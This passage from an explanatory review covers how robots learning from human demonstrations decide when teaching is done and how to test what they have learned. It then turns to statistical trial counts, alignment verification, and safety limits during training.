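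Their method chooses the starting point where a demonstration should reveal the most about the robot's serious mistakes. Like Trinh and colleagues' stopping condition, it aims for a high probability that regret is below a threshold. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with two starting points, a version of the method reached 90% confidence within 50 demonstrated actions that regret was below 0.1, and its true regret was zero.

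Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. If the robot has four possible actions and γ is 0.9, the limit for a grid of this size is more than a trillion. The proof shows that teaching will end, but the limit is too high to help a teacher plan a lesson. The method also assumes that the robot knows how error-prone its teacher is, and so far it works only for tasks with a limited number of situations.

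### Stopping when questions cost more than they teach

A robot that learns from questions can weigh what it still has to learn against the effort of teaching it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a robot that starts with demonstrations and then asks its teacher to choose between pairs of motions. It stops when even the best question would cost more than it is worth:

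max [I(θ; q | Q) − c(Q)] < 0

I is the expected information gain from the answer, as in the example of the robot stacking dishes, and c(Q) is the cost of the question, such as the teacher's time. In that example, the most useful question was worth 0.71 bits at first. Once the robot is 95% sure what the teacher wants, its remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so no question can be worth more than that. If c(Q) is 0.3 bits for every question, the robot should ask at first but stop once it is 95% sure.

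Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the best question is not worth asking now, no series of questions will be worthwhile either. The answers partly repeat one another, so on average a question is worth no more after other questions than before them. The robot therefore has no reason to ask a question that is not worthwhile by itself just because it might lead to better ones.

In simulations of four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The researchers tuned the cost on 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others. They did not test the rule with people, and the designer must still decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth.

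The information rule can also give a different result from the regret rule. Suppose the coffee robot is unsure whether the teacher's penalty for carrying coffee above the laptop is 6 or 60 points per metre. It should take the detour in either case, so its regret is zero and teaching can stop under the regret rule. Under the information rule, the robot may keep asking about the exact number. The information rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, since resolving a 5% doubt gives at most 0.29 bits whether the result would be a longer walk or a ruined laptop. The regret rule can account for severity, provided the teacher sets the quantile above 95%.

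### Mistakes by simulated and human teachers

To test the regret rule with less reliable teachers, Trinh and colleagues made some of the simulated demonstrations suboptimal. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of false declarations of readiness rose faster, but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The robot did not ask for more demonstrations when more of them were suboptimal, so a teacher could not tell from the length of the lesson that their examples were poor.

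The researchers then recruited 11 people to teach simulated robots in the grid and driving tasks through a website. Each person taught with all three stopping rules without knowing which was in use. The regret rule used a threshold of 0.3 and the 95% quantile. Once the robot reported that it had enough demonstrations, participants looked at its policy and rated how well it matched what they wanted on a scale from 1 to 5.

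| | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks. It also received the highest ratings, but the differences were not significant (p between 0.05 and 0.1). At the same threshold, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose more informative examples, whereas the simulated teacher chose at random. On average, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, within the range the rule had tolerated in simulation.

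The robot always decided when to stop, so the study cannot show whether the rule does better than people's own judgement, which Habibian and colleagues had tested with robots that asked questions. The study also gave the robot an important advantage, because every objective was one it could represent. In the grid task, participants were given weights for the robot's features. In the driving task, they made up their own weights, but for a fixed list of features such as lanes and collisions.

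### How a robot can certify itself wrongly

The robot's 95% confidence is a probability within its own model, so it means little if the model leaves out something the teacher cares about. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot evaluates the task using the same features as the teacher, which they call a strong but common assumption.

Suppose the coffee robot has no feature for the laptop. It measures only path length and cup height, and the direct path and the detour run at the same height. It considers two objectives, "take a short path" and "take a short path and keep the cup low". Under either one, the teacher would take the detour by mistake 20% of the time, so each detour the robot sees leaves its belief in each objective at 50%.

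Both objectives favour the direct path, so the robot calculates a regret of zero. It could declare itself ready before the first demonstration, and its calculated regret would stay at zero however many detours the teacher demonstrated. If it then carries the coffee across the laptop, it scores −2.8, compared with −1.7 for the detour and −2.25 for a random choice, so its true normalised regret is 2.

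A feature that happens to fit the demonstrations can be just as misleading. Suppose the robot also measures how far it travels over the left half of the desk, and the laptop is there during the lesson. After two demonstrated detours, the robot assigns a 95% probability to the teacher wanting it to avoid the left half. It reports that it has learned enough and performs perfectly until someone moves the laptop to the right, when it may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

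| Check | No feature fits the detours | "Left half" fits the detours |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rule | Declares the robot ready | Declares the robot ready |
| Unchanged policy | Declares the robot ready | Declares the robot ready |
| Held-out demonstrations from the same desk | Reveal the mistake | Declare the robot ready |
| Estimating β from the demonstrations | Reveals a poor fit | Finds a good fit |
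| Trial with the laptop on the right | Reveals the mistake | Reveals the mistake |

The held-out rule needed more demonstrations in the simulations, but it can expose a missing feature because it compares the robot's policy with what the teacher did. Estimating β, which measures how closely the teacher seems to follow any of the robot's objectives, can also expose one. Neither check helps when another feature explains the demonstrations well.

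*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* includes an experiment in which this happened. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table while trying to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency and for its distance from the table and from a laptop, but none for its distance from a person. With one starting position, the estimated β was low, which indicated that the robot's features explained the demonstrations poorly. With another, some of the paths also kept clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from these that it should avoid the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it considered all 12 demonstrations, because the other paths ignored the laptop. More varied demonstrations can therefore help expose a missing feature.

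Even with the right features, the calculation covers only the situations the robot includes in it. A robot that includes only an empty desk could correctly report that it is ready for that desk, but a teacher might think it is ready for any desk.

### When the teacher's errors do not fit the model

The robot's confidence also depends on β. In the coffee example, β is 2, so a teacher who wants the shortest path takes the detour by mistake 20% of the time. If the robot assumed a β of 10, it would expect that mistake less than once in a thousand demonstrations. After a single mistaken detour, it would be 99.9% sure that the teacher wanted to protect the laptop and would certify itself with the wrong objective.

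Brown and Niekum found this effect in simulations where the teacher chose a random action 20% of the time. Their bound was accurate when the robot's β was above 1 and no higher than 10. At 50, the bound often underestimated the true regret. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert teachers, so a robot with a standard setting could be overconfident about a beginner's lessons. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating each teacher's reliability before the lesson.

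The model also treats every demonstration as separate evidence. If a teacher takes the second detour only out of habit, it should count for less than the first, but it still raises the robot's confidence from 82% to 95%. Brown and Niekum removed repeated actions from their data because frequent repetition could distort the result.

More demonstrations do not always correct a robot's mistaken belief. In a simulated reaching task, Bıyık and colleagues found that a robot learned more slowly from questions when it started with three demonstrations instead of one. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to give in this task, and that several poor ones can make the robot more certain of the wrong weights.

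### How researchers decide that neural policies have enough data

To use the regret rule, a robot needs a belief about the teacher's objective, and it has to find the best policy for every sampled objective after each new demonstration. Trinh and colleagues found this slow even in simple simulations. Many current robots have no such belief, because their neural networks copy the teacher's actions directly. Researchers usually test these robots to decide whether they have enough data.

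*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compares four neural policies on a low-cost robot arm, shows how hard a flat learning curve can be to interpret. One policy, ACT, succeeded in 37 of 40 trials after 100 demonstrations and in 35 of 40 after 200. It may have reached its limit at about 90%, or it may have needed longer training, since it went through the smallest dataset 130 times but the largest only about eight times. A version of another policy, π0.5, did not improve between 25 and 200 demonstrations, but with 200 it was trained on each image only about twice. The teacher therefore can't rely on a flat curve alone to decide when to stop, because the network may just need longer training.

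In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success fell as the dataset grew for some combinations of policy and task, and for many others it did not rise steadily. The paper suggests that larger datasets contain more varied movements, which do not necessarily help the robot learn. A rule that stops teaching at the first drop in success could therefore stop too soon.

A neural policy can still help choose the next demonstration. *DISEIL* (2026) uses the policy's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct actions, to flag places where it needs more data. The threshold is a quantile of the policy's training losses, and the system recalculates it after each round. Because the threshold moves with the policy, it can show where the policy is weak compared with the rest of its training, but not whether the policy is good enough to use. The experiments ran for 20 rounds.

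*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) sets a lower target for the teacher. The robot starts with a policy trained on many other tasks and receives only one or a few demonstrations. These are sufficient if they bring the robot close enough to success to improve by practising alone. The teacher has less to do, but the robot has to practise while it is still unreliable and needs a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded.

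## Testing what the robot has learned, and how many trials it takes

A teacher can test any robot by letting it attempt the task, even if its neural network does not represent a belief about objectives. What the teacher can conclude depends on which situations they try, how many they try, and when they decide to stop.

### How people test a robot they have taught

Cakmak and Takayama (2014), in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, left 30 people aged 19 to 70 alone with a two-armed PR2 robot. Participants moved its arms by hand and said "save pose" to record each position. When they said "execute skill", the robot moved through the saved poses in order, so they could test a skill whenever they liked. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of less than four minutes. The last of the four tasks was to make the robot fold a towel in half.

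| | Manual only | With tutorial | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose robot folded the towel | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time spent teaching the first task | 12.1 min | 4.8 min | 4.2 min |
| Share of their understanding that people credited to trial and error | 45% | 20% | 29% |

With ten people per group, the differences in towel folding may be due to chance. The people who had only the manual learned largely by experimenting. They needed about five minutes for the third task, although it was harder than the first. Cakmak and Takayama conclude that trial and error is essential for learning to program the robot.

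Teachers did not always discover their mistakes quickly. Whenever someone told the robot to hold its right arm still, it answered "Right arm holding", even if the arm was already stiff. One man thought the command told the robot to hold a certain pose, and he taught the first skill by forcing the stiff arm into position. He noticed his mistake only when he discovered the command that releases the arm. Running the skill would not have revealed the mistake, because the robot replays a pose the same way however the arm got there. The researchers later changed the answer to "Right arm already holding". They did not report how often people ran a skill before moving on.

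The PR2 only replayed poses, so a successful run showed little about how it would do if the table were arranged differently. *Train your robot in AR* (2025) describes a study at the Honda Research Institute Europe with a robot that could generalise. For about 13 weeks, staff could put on an augmented-reality headset in a lobby and teach a virtual robot to prepare food. After a demonstration, such as toasting bread, the robot summarised what it had learned and asked whether the appliance would work with similar foods. To test the robot, people looked at a food and said, for example, "Make it hot". If the robot found a plan, a transparent copy of the robot acted it out.

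The researchers analysed data from 33 people, most of them at ease with technology. Sixteen came back for a second session, and only two of those for more. Thirteen people never asked for a plan. The requests of the other 20 ended as follows:

| Result | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The robot showed a complete plan | 23.4% |
| It found no plan because it had not generalised far enough | 56.4% |
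| It found a plan but could not carry out all the movements | 11.7% |
| The food was already in the requested state | 8.5% |

The paper counts 84 requests, although these shares and its average of 4.7 requests per person fit a total of 94.

In 19 cases, people asked for something they had neither demonstrated nor answered a question about. They presumably assumed that the robot had generalised to a whole category of food, but it found a plan for only six of these requests. The other 13 gave people a reason to drop that assumption, but the robot did not explain why it had failed, and one participant complained that this was "not clear". About a quarter of the unsuccessful requests failed for reasons other than missing knowledge, so a test could also lead someone to believe wrongly that the robot had not learned a lesson.

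The study did not measure people's beliefs before and after a test, so it cannot show how often testing corrected them. People who came back for a second session rated their understanding of the robot slightly lower after it than after the first, but the difference was not significant.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot arm delivers coffee ten times without a mistake. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

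(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot succeeds in all ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.26. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time.

| Trials, all successful | The failure rate may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

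If a robot completes more than about 20 trials without failing, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. At 25 seconds per trial, as in Sena and Howard's plant nursery, these tests take about 25 minutes and just over two hours, not counting the time to put everything back in place. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 5% from 59 to 93. A robot that passes the 5% test still might not be good enough. If it delivers coffee three times a day and fails 5% of the time, the owner can expect an accident about once a week.

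The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that their situations are typical of the robot's future work. Fifty-nine deliveries to the same spot on the same desk show that the robot can reach that spot, but they provide almost no evidence that it can reach the rest of the desk.

### Five successes in a row

Few teachers will run 59 trials, and they may be tempted to test only until the robot succeeds five times in a row. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of succeeding in all of its first five trials. Its chance of eventually passing the test is higher, because the teacher keeps testing after a failure and the robot gets another chance at five successes in a row.

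| True success rate | Succeeds in the first five trials | Has five in a row somewhere in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 25% |
| 70% | 17% | 73% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% |

A robot that fails three times in ten will therefore probably pass within 20 trials. On average, it needs 16 or 17 trials to succeed five times in a row, and it fails about five times along the way. The rule discards those failures, although they are the teacher's best evidence.

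### Looking after every trial

A teacher could avoid this mistake by fixing the number of trials in advance and judging the robot only at the end. That wastes time when the answer is clear early, and it leaves the teacher unable to decide when the result is close. Sequential tests allow a decision after every trial by setting a stricter standard from the start.

A simple version is based on an idea the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the teacher hopes for a success rate of 95% and wants to rule out one of 70% or less. The teacher keeps a ratio that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36, because a robot with the higher success rate is 1.36 times as likely to succeed. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. The teacher accepts the robot once the ratio reaches 20.

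| Record so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 4.6 | Continue |
| 10 successes | 21.2 | Accept |
| 10 successes, 1 early failure | 3.5 | Continue |
| 16 successes, 1 early failure | 22.1 | Accept |

If the true success rate is 70% or less, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the teacher continues. A failure does not end the test, but it takes about six more successes to make up for it. This sequential test lets the teacher check the results after each trial, and it needs ten successes in a row to rule out a rate of 70%, compared with nine if the number of trials is fixed in advance.

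Teachers may also want to know whether another lesson improved the robot. That requires comparing its policies from before and after the lesson, and both succeed partly by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated a tester applying an ordinary statistical test after every trial. The rate of false conclusions rose above the 5% limit that holds when the test is applied only once, because each additional test is another chance for luck to produce a convincing difference.

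Their own method, STEP, works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials for each policy and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 50 trials and 5%.
2. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials, so that each one adds 0.1 percentage points.
3. For every score that could arise, it calculates how likely that score is if the policies are equally good. It then marks as many scores as possible as reasons to stop, while keeping the total risk within the amount available so far.
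4. After each pair of trials, the tester compares the actual score with the marked ones and either stops or continues.

For example, suppose both policies succeed half the time. The probability that the new one succeeds in all of its first three trials while the old one fails in all three is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The limit on risk by then is only 0.3%, so the test must continue. If the new policy has four successes and the old one has none after four trials each, the probability is 0.39% and the limit is 0.4%. STEP could stop there if it had used none of the risk earlier.

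Snyder and colleagues tried the method on real robots. For the first two comparisons in the table, they first ran 50 trials per policy or condition, then worked out how many STEP would have needed.

| What they compared | Success rates | Trials needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, earlier and later in training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
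| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

Small differences take more trials to detect than large ones. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the two carrot policies differ by eight percentage points, a reliable decision would require a limit of about 500 trials for each policy. A lesson that improved a household robot by eight points would be well worth giving, but its teacher could hardly confirm the improvement by counting successes. If the test reached no decision, the lesson might still have worked.

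A robot that has improved may still not be ready. The better towel policy failed in 4 of its 50 trials, so its failure rate could still be as high as 17%. STEP handles only success and failure, so it cannot give partial credit for a half-folded towel.

### Results that go out of date

All these calculations assume that the robot's policy stays the same during the trials. The two towel policies came from a single training run on 300 demonstrations and differed only in how long the network had trained. Anyone who tested the first and then used the second would have underestimated the robot by 36 percentage points.

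Performance can also get worse with more training. Chen and colleagues' shirt-folding robot folded a crumpled shirt in one of 12 attempts earlier in training and in none later. A new demonstration changes weights that affect the robot's behaviour in many situations, as the trainer's disapproval of one placement did in the Tetris agent. A correction for the left side of the desk may therefore alter what the robot does on the right.

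Suppose a teacher gives six lessons and runs ten trials after each, and all 60 succeed. If the policy had stayed the same, the upper limit on its failure rate would be just below 5%. But only the last ten trials tested the present policy, so the limit is still 26%. The earlier results would count only if the teacher could show that the later lessons had not made the policy worse.

Alternating lessons and tests also brings back the problem of repeated looking. If a robot's success rate stays at 70% despite ten lessons, and the teacher runs five trials after each one, there is about an 84% chance that the robot will succeed in all five trials at least once. The teacher would then probably credit the latest lesson. It is safer to finish teaching, leave the policy unchanged and start a new count. If the robot fails one of those trials and the teacher demonstrates that situation, success there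 on the next attempt shows only that the robot has learned the demonstrated case.

Some robots keep learning after the teacher has left. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, writes that if a robot keeps rewriting its own policy, testers need to check how it learns as well as how it currently performs. For robots that ask for corrections, Kolhar recommends testing separately whether the robot recognises when it is unsure and whether it learns correctly from the answer. This is an engineer's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it follows from the same arithmetic, since past successes don't count as trials of a policy that did not yet exist.

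### A perfect record on the wrong desk

Running more trials does not make up for choosing them badly. In the coffee example, the robot passes a trial on an empty desk whether or not it has learned to protect the laptop. The teacher could find out which objective the robot has learned from one trial with a laptop in the way, whereas 299 clean trials on empty desks would show only that the failure rate there is below 1%.

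The teacher also has to decide what counts as success. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes a robot that is rewarded for placing a cup of water in the right spot. The robot can earn the full reward even if it spills water on electronic equipment along the way, and a test that checks only where the cup ends up would not detect the spill either.

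Bharadhwaj proposes that several people watch the robot's attempts in short sections and mark each section as acceptable or not. A sheet supplied with the robot would list the percentage of acceptable sections for each task. This would record the spill, but the percentage might not show how serious it was, because a robot that ruins a laptop in one section out of ten would still score 90%.

### A driving test for objectives

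In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a way to test robots with as few questions as possible, choosing the situations to test rather than waiting for them to arise by chance. They call a robot aligned to within ε if its regret is at most ε in every situation, and exactly aligned if ε is zero.

Each question asks the robot which of two paths it prefers. If θ lists the robot's own weights, it gives the right answer when:

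θ · [Φ(better path) − Φ(worse path)] > 0

"Better" and "worse" mean scoring higher or lower on the teacher's objective. In the coffee example, the teacher's weights are −1 per metre of path and −6 per metre above the laptop. The direct path is 1.0 metre long, and if there is a laptop, 0.3 metres of the path are above it. The table shows tests of two robots that have learned different weights from the teacher's.

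| Question | Right answer | Robot with weights −1 and 0 | Robot with weights −1 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desk: direct path or 1.7-metre detour? | Direct path | Right | Right |
| Laptop: direct path or 1.7-metre detour? | Detour | Wrong | Right |
| Laptop: direct path or 2.5-metre detour? | Detour | Wrong | Wrong |

The second robot has the wrong weights but behaves correctly when a 1.7-metre detour is available. If a wall of books makes the detour longer, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop, because its penalty for doing so is too small. The last question exposes this error. It also makes the middle question unnecessary, because any robot that penalises long paths but takes the 2.5-metre detour would also take the shorter one. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such redundant questions.

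They prove that passing the test guarantees exact alignment under these assumptions:

- The tester knows their own objective exactly.
- The robot always chooses what is best under some objective, and its answers reflect that objective.
- Both objectives are weighted sums of the same features.
- The test covers the environment in which the robot will work.

The proof also works if the tester can read the robot's weights directly or ask how it values particular situations, but not if the tester can only see what the robot does. A robot that takes the detour once might take the direct path next time, so no number of correct actions proves that it will always act correctly.

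In one simulated grid, a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing test situations for robots that reveal only their actions. The most accurate method, which was nearly perfect, took situations from a small set of paths that would be especially informative for teaching the objective. Another method needed fewer situations but passed more misaligned robots.

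Most people cannot write down their weights. A program can instead ask them many times which of two paths they prefer, then build the test from their answers. The researchers tried this in a driving simulation. With a simulated person, one test classified every robot correctly using only six of the original 100 questions. In a small pilot study with real human preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate, which is too low for a teacher to rely on it alone.

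The six-question test is much shorter than 59 random trials, but it gives no failure rate, and its result depends on its assumptions being correct. Random trials put an upper bound on the failure rate without assuming anything about how the robot makes decisions. If the program that writes the short test has no feature for the laptop, the test will include no questions about laptops. A robot that also lacks that feature could then pass, for much the same reason that it could wrongly certify itself under the regret rule.

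Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially designed environments can verify a robot to within ε for every environment with the same set of situations and the same objective. In each one, the robot can either stay where it is or gamble between the best and the worst situation. Suppose a situation is worth 0.6 to the teacher on a scale from 0 to 1. An aligned robot should stay if the chance of the best outcome is 55% and gamble if it is 65%. If it does both, it values the situation at between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester must see the robot's choice in every situation, though, so even two environments can require a great many observations. No household could build such an environment, but the result shows that a test can reveal a robot's objective without resembling its future work.

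### Situations where the choice matters

Instead of setting questions, the teacher could let the robot show the situations it considers most important. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of an action's value, as in Sophie's Kitchen, and t is a threshold the designer chooses. For example, on an open motorway, a small change of speed hardly matters. When the car in front brakes hard, almost every action except braking is bad, so the situation is critical.

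With a threshold of 0.5, a coffee robot that protects the laptop and one that wants only the shortest path would show their teacher the following:

| Robot's objective | Desk | Direct path | Detour | Best minus average | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the laptop | With laptop | −2.8 | −1.7 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Protect the laptop | Empty | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.35 | No |
| Shortest path | With laptop | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.35 | No |
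| Shortest path | Empty | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.35 | No |

The robot that ignores the laptop leaves it out of this display, so the teacher has to notice an omission rather than an obvious mistake. A teacher who notices can refuse to use the robot, or watch it closely and take over when a laptop is nearby.

The researchers tested how people react to different errors in such a display. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a program that played Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. One group was told only that the program won 95% of its games. The other five groups saw sets of critical situations that the researchers had put together by hand, with at most one error in each set.

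People who saw the program choose a wrong action trusted it much less, and were less willing to use it, than people who saw a correct set of important situations (p < 0.0001). When the set left out an important situation or included an unimportant one, people's ratings did not change significantly. They took control somewhat more often, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The shortest-path coffee robot would make the kind of error that people found hard to spot.

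Almost half of the people who had seen the program act correctly in an important situation still chose to take control in a similar one. The researchers suggest that because Pong is a simple game, people were more willing to assume that the program could also handle situations they had not seen. After a further study with trained policies, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot better after seeing critical situations than after just watching it act over time.

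In one of their tests, Brown and colleagues chose the critical situations by the tester's objective instead of the robot's, then checked what the robot did in them. In the coffee example, the test would then include the desk with the laptop even if the robot did not rate it as critical. In the simulated grids, this method needed many more situations than the other two because several often tested the same thing. A teacher without any software could still use the idea by first setting up the situations in which a wrong choice would do the most harm, and counting successes afterwards. With a real robot, those are also the most dangerous trials, so the teacher might start with an empty cup and an old keyboard in place of the laptop.

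## Why testing a partly trained robot can be unsafe, and how to reduce the risk

The teacher learns most from a trial in which a robot with the wrong objective would act differently from a robot with the right one. In the coffee example, the teacher has to put the laptop on the shortest path. A robot that has learned only to take that path will carry the coffee over the keyboard and may cause the accident the teacher wants to prevent.

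### Trials that risk the accident

| Test | Robot that protects the laptop | Robot that wants the shortest path | What the teacher learns | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desk | Direct path | Direct path | Nothing about the laptop | A wet desk |
| Laptop in the way | Detour | Direct path | Which objective the robot has | A ruined laptop |
| Old keyboard and empty cup | Detour, if it treats the keyboard as a laptop | Direct path | The same, if the props are realistic enough | A scratched keyboard |

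Skipping the dangerous trial can be riskier than running it. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20% chance the robot has the wrong objective, and that one cup in ten spills when the arm passes over the laptop. A single trial with the laptop in place has a 2% chance of ruining it. If the teacher skips the trial and the robot delivers coffee three times a day, the chance of a ruined laptop within a week is about 18%. The teacher therefore needs a less risky way to get the information the trial would provide.

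Using props is the cheapest way to make a test safer, although the robot may not treat them like the real objects. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem with the common practice of training a robot in isolation, where it can't break anything important. If the robot will later work around people, an isolated space is a poor substitute for its workplace because it has no people in it.

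Another risk is that a robot learning by trial and error may have to do something harmful before it learns to avoid it. In Sophie's Kitchen, the game in which players train an animated cook, putting the spoon in the oven ends the attempt in failure. If all of Sophie's estimates start at zero, nothing discourages her from doing this at first. Her estimate for that action falls to −0.3 only after she tries it and receives a reward of −1.

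Good teaching does not remove this risk. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt the game, and one of them trained Sophie five times with rewards and hints, using the best possible strategy. Sophie still failed an average of 3.2 times per session.

### Teachers within reach

A teacher who guides a robot arm by hand, or pushes it to correct its movement, stands where it can hit them. They may also reach into its workspace to put objects back between trials. Their main protection is their own attention, which an encouraging progress indicator might reduce.

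Suppose one in 100 actions the robot begins would cause harm if not stopped, and the teacher fails to stop one in 20 of these. Then one action in 2,000 causes harm. If the robot improves until only one action in 500 would cause harm, but the teacher relaxes and fails to stop one in four of these, the rate is still one in 2,000.

Whether progress indicators have this effect is unknown. People in the chair-assembly study trusted the robot more when a monitor showed what it had learned, and people who misread the PR2's gaze felt better informed than they were. But neither study measured how well participants watched for danger. The Tetris study of progress bars had no robot that could hurt anyone.

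The closest evidence is one teacher's diary of 25 sessions with a tutoring robot, analysed in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019). She wrote that she let the robot carry out more of its suggestions over time, although the recorded number did not rise. She became comfortable enough to type notes while supervising it, but she never trusted it completely. The diary shows how one person's caution developed, but not how a progress display would have affected it, because her robot had none.

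Press reports show that robots can move violently during training and tests. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. A month later, the Russian news site Москва 24 reported in *Гуманоидный робот атаковал инженера во время испытаний в Китае* (2026) that a humanoid had "attacked" an engineer during tests in China. A humanoid that is losing its balance can also swing its limbs hard, so the incident need not have involved the intention that "attacked" suggests. These are news reports, not accident investigations, so they are weak evidence about causes and don't show how often teachers get hurt.

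### Limits on force and speed

Held and colleagues propose that a robot in a new place should start with little force and use more only once it has moved safely there. They limit its torque, the turning force at each joint. Their rule keeps the expected damage below a level D that the designer is willing to accept:

p × T ≤ D

Here p is the share of time in which the robot breaks a safety rule, such as "keep the cup upright", and T is the torque limit. The rule assumes that the robot does damage only when it breaks the safety rule, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque. The robot then repeats four steps:

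1. It starts with a torque limit below D, so the expected damage stays within bounds even if all its movements are unsafe.
2. It makes several attempts at the task and updates its policy.
3. It measures p, then adds the most that p could rise because of the new policy and a new torque limit.
4. It divides D by this worst case to get the next torque limit.

In their simulations, D was 0.5 and the highest torque limit was 3 newton-metres:

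| Worst-case share of unsafe time | Torque limit (newton-metres) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 16.7% or less | 3.0 |

The prediction in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. The robot draws its torques from a bell curve, and the learning method limits how far each update can shift that curve. With the settings Held and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the old and new curves overlap by at least 87%. The researchers assume that every action in the other 13% could be unsafe, so they add about 13 percentage points to p for each update. A robot therefore reaches the full 3 newton-metres only if it tips the cup less than about 4% of the time.

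The limit also rises slowly. It started at 0.1 newton-metres and could increase by at most 5% per update, so it needed at least 70 updates to reach 3 newton-metres. With five ten-second attempts per update, that is almost an hour of movement, not counting the time to refill the cup.

The task was to swirl a cup in a circle without tilting it. Held and colleagues trained the policy in one simulation, then moved it to another in which the robot had much lighter parts and less damping. The expected damage was high in the early attempts with a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres, but the adjustable limit kept it below D. When the researchers left out either of the two predictions in step 3, the damage exceeded D. With the full method, the damage still sometimes exceeded D when each update used only a few attempts.

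In 8.3 minutes of swirling a cup full of almonds, a real PR2 using the method spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without torque limits (p < 0.05, five repetitions).

The PR2 also shows how practical constraints can weaken a guarantee. Its joints had so much friction that the researchers had to start the limit at 1.8 newton-metres, above the D of 1.3. The first attempts were therefore within bounds only if the robot tipped the cup no more than 72% of the time. In the three reported runs, the measured damage stayed below D.

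A torque limit works best against collisions. It assumes that damage grows with torque, which is false when a robot spills coffee on a laptop, because the coffee ruins the laptop however gently the robot pours. The designer must also have written a safety rule that covers the laptop. Limiting the average with D still allows a rare serious accident as long as most attempts go well.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits speed for a similar reason. When someone works beside a robot to program it, a reduced-speed mode keeps the tool at or below 250 millimetres per second. The person also holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench their hand. If they take half a second to react, the tool moves up to 12.5 centimetres before it starts to brake, compared with 50 centimetres at one metre per second.

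But slow trials can hide problems. Coffee that stays in the cup at 250 millimetres per second may spill at full speed. In Held and colleagues' experiments, the policy received the torque limit as an input and could act differently at each setting, so a success at low torque did not test how the policy would act at high torque.

### Approval before each action

A teacher could also see what the robot is about to do and stop it in time. Senft and his colleagues call their version of this SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies). In the kitchen game, Sophie looked at the object or place she was about to use and waited two seconds. If the player clicked on something else, Sophie used that instead; otherwise, she went ahead.

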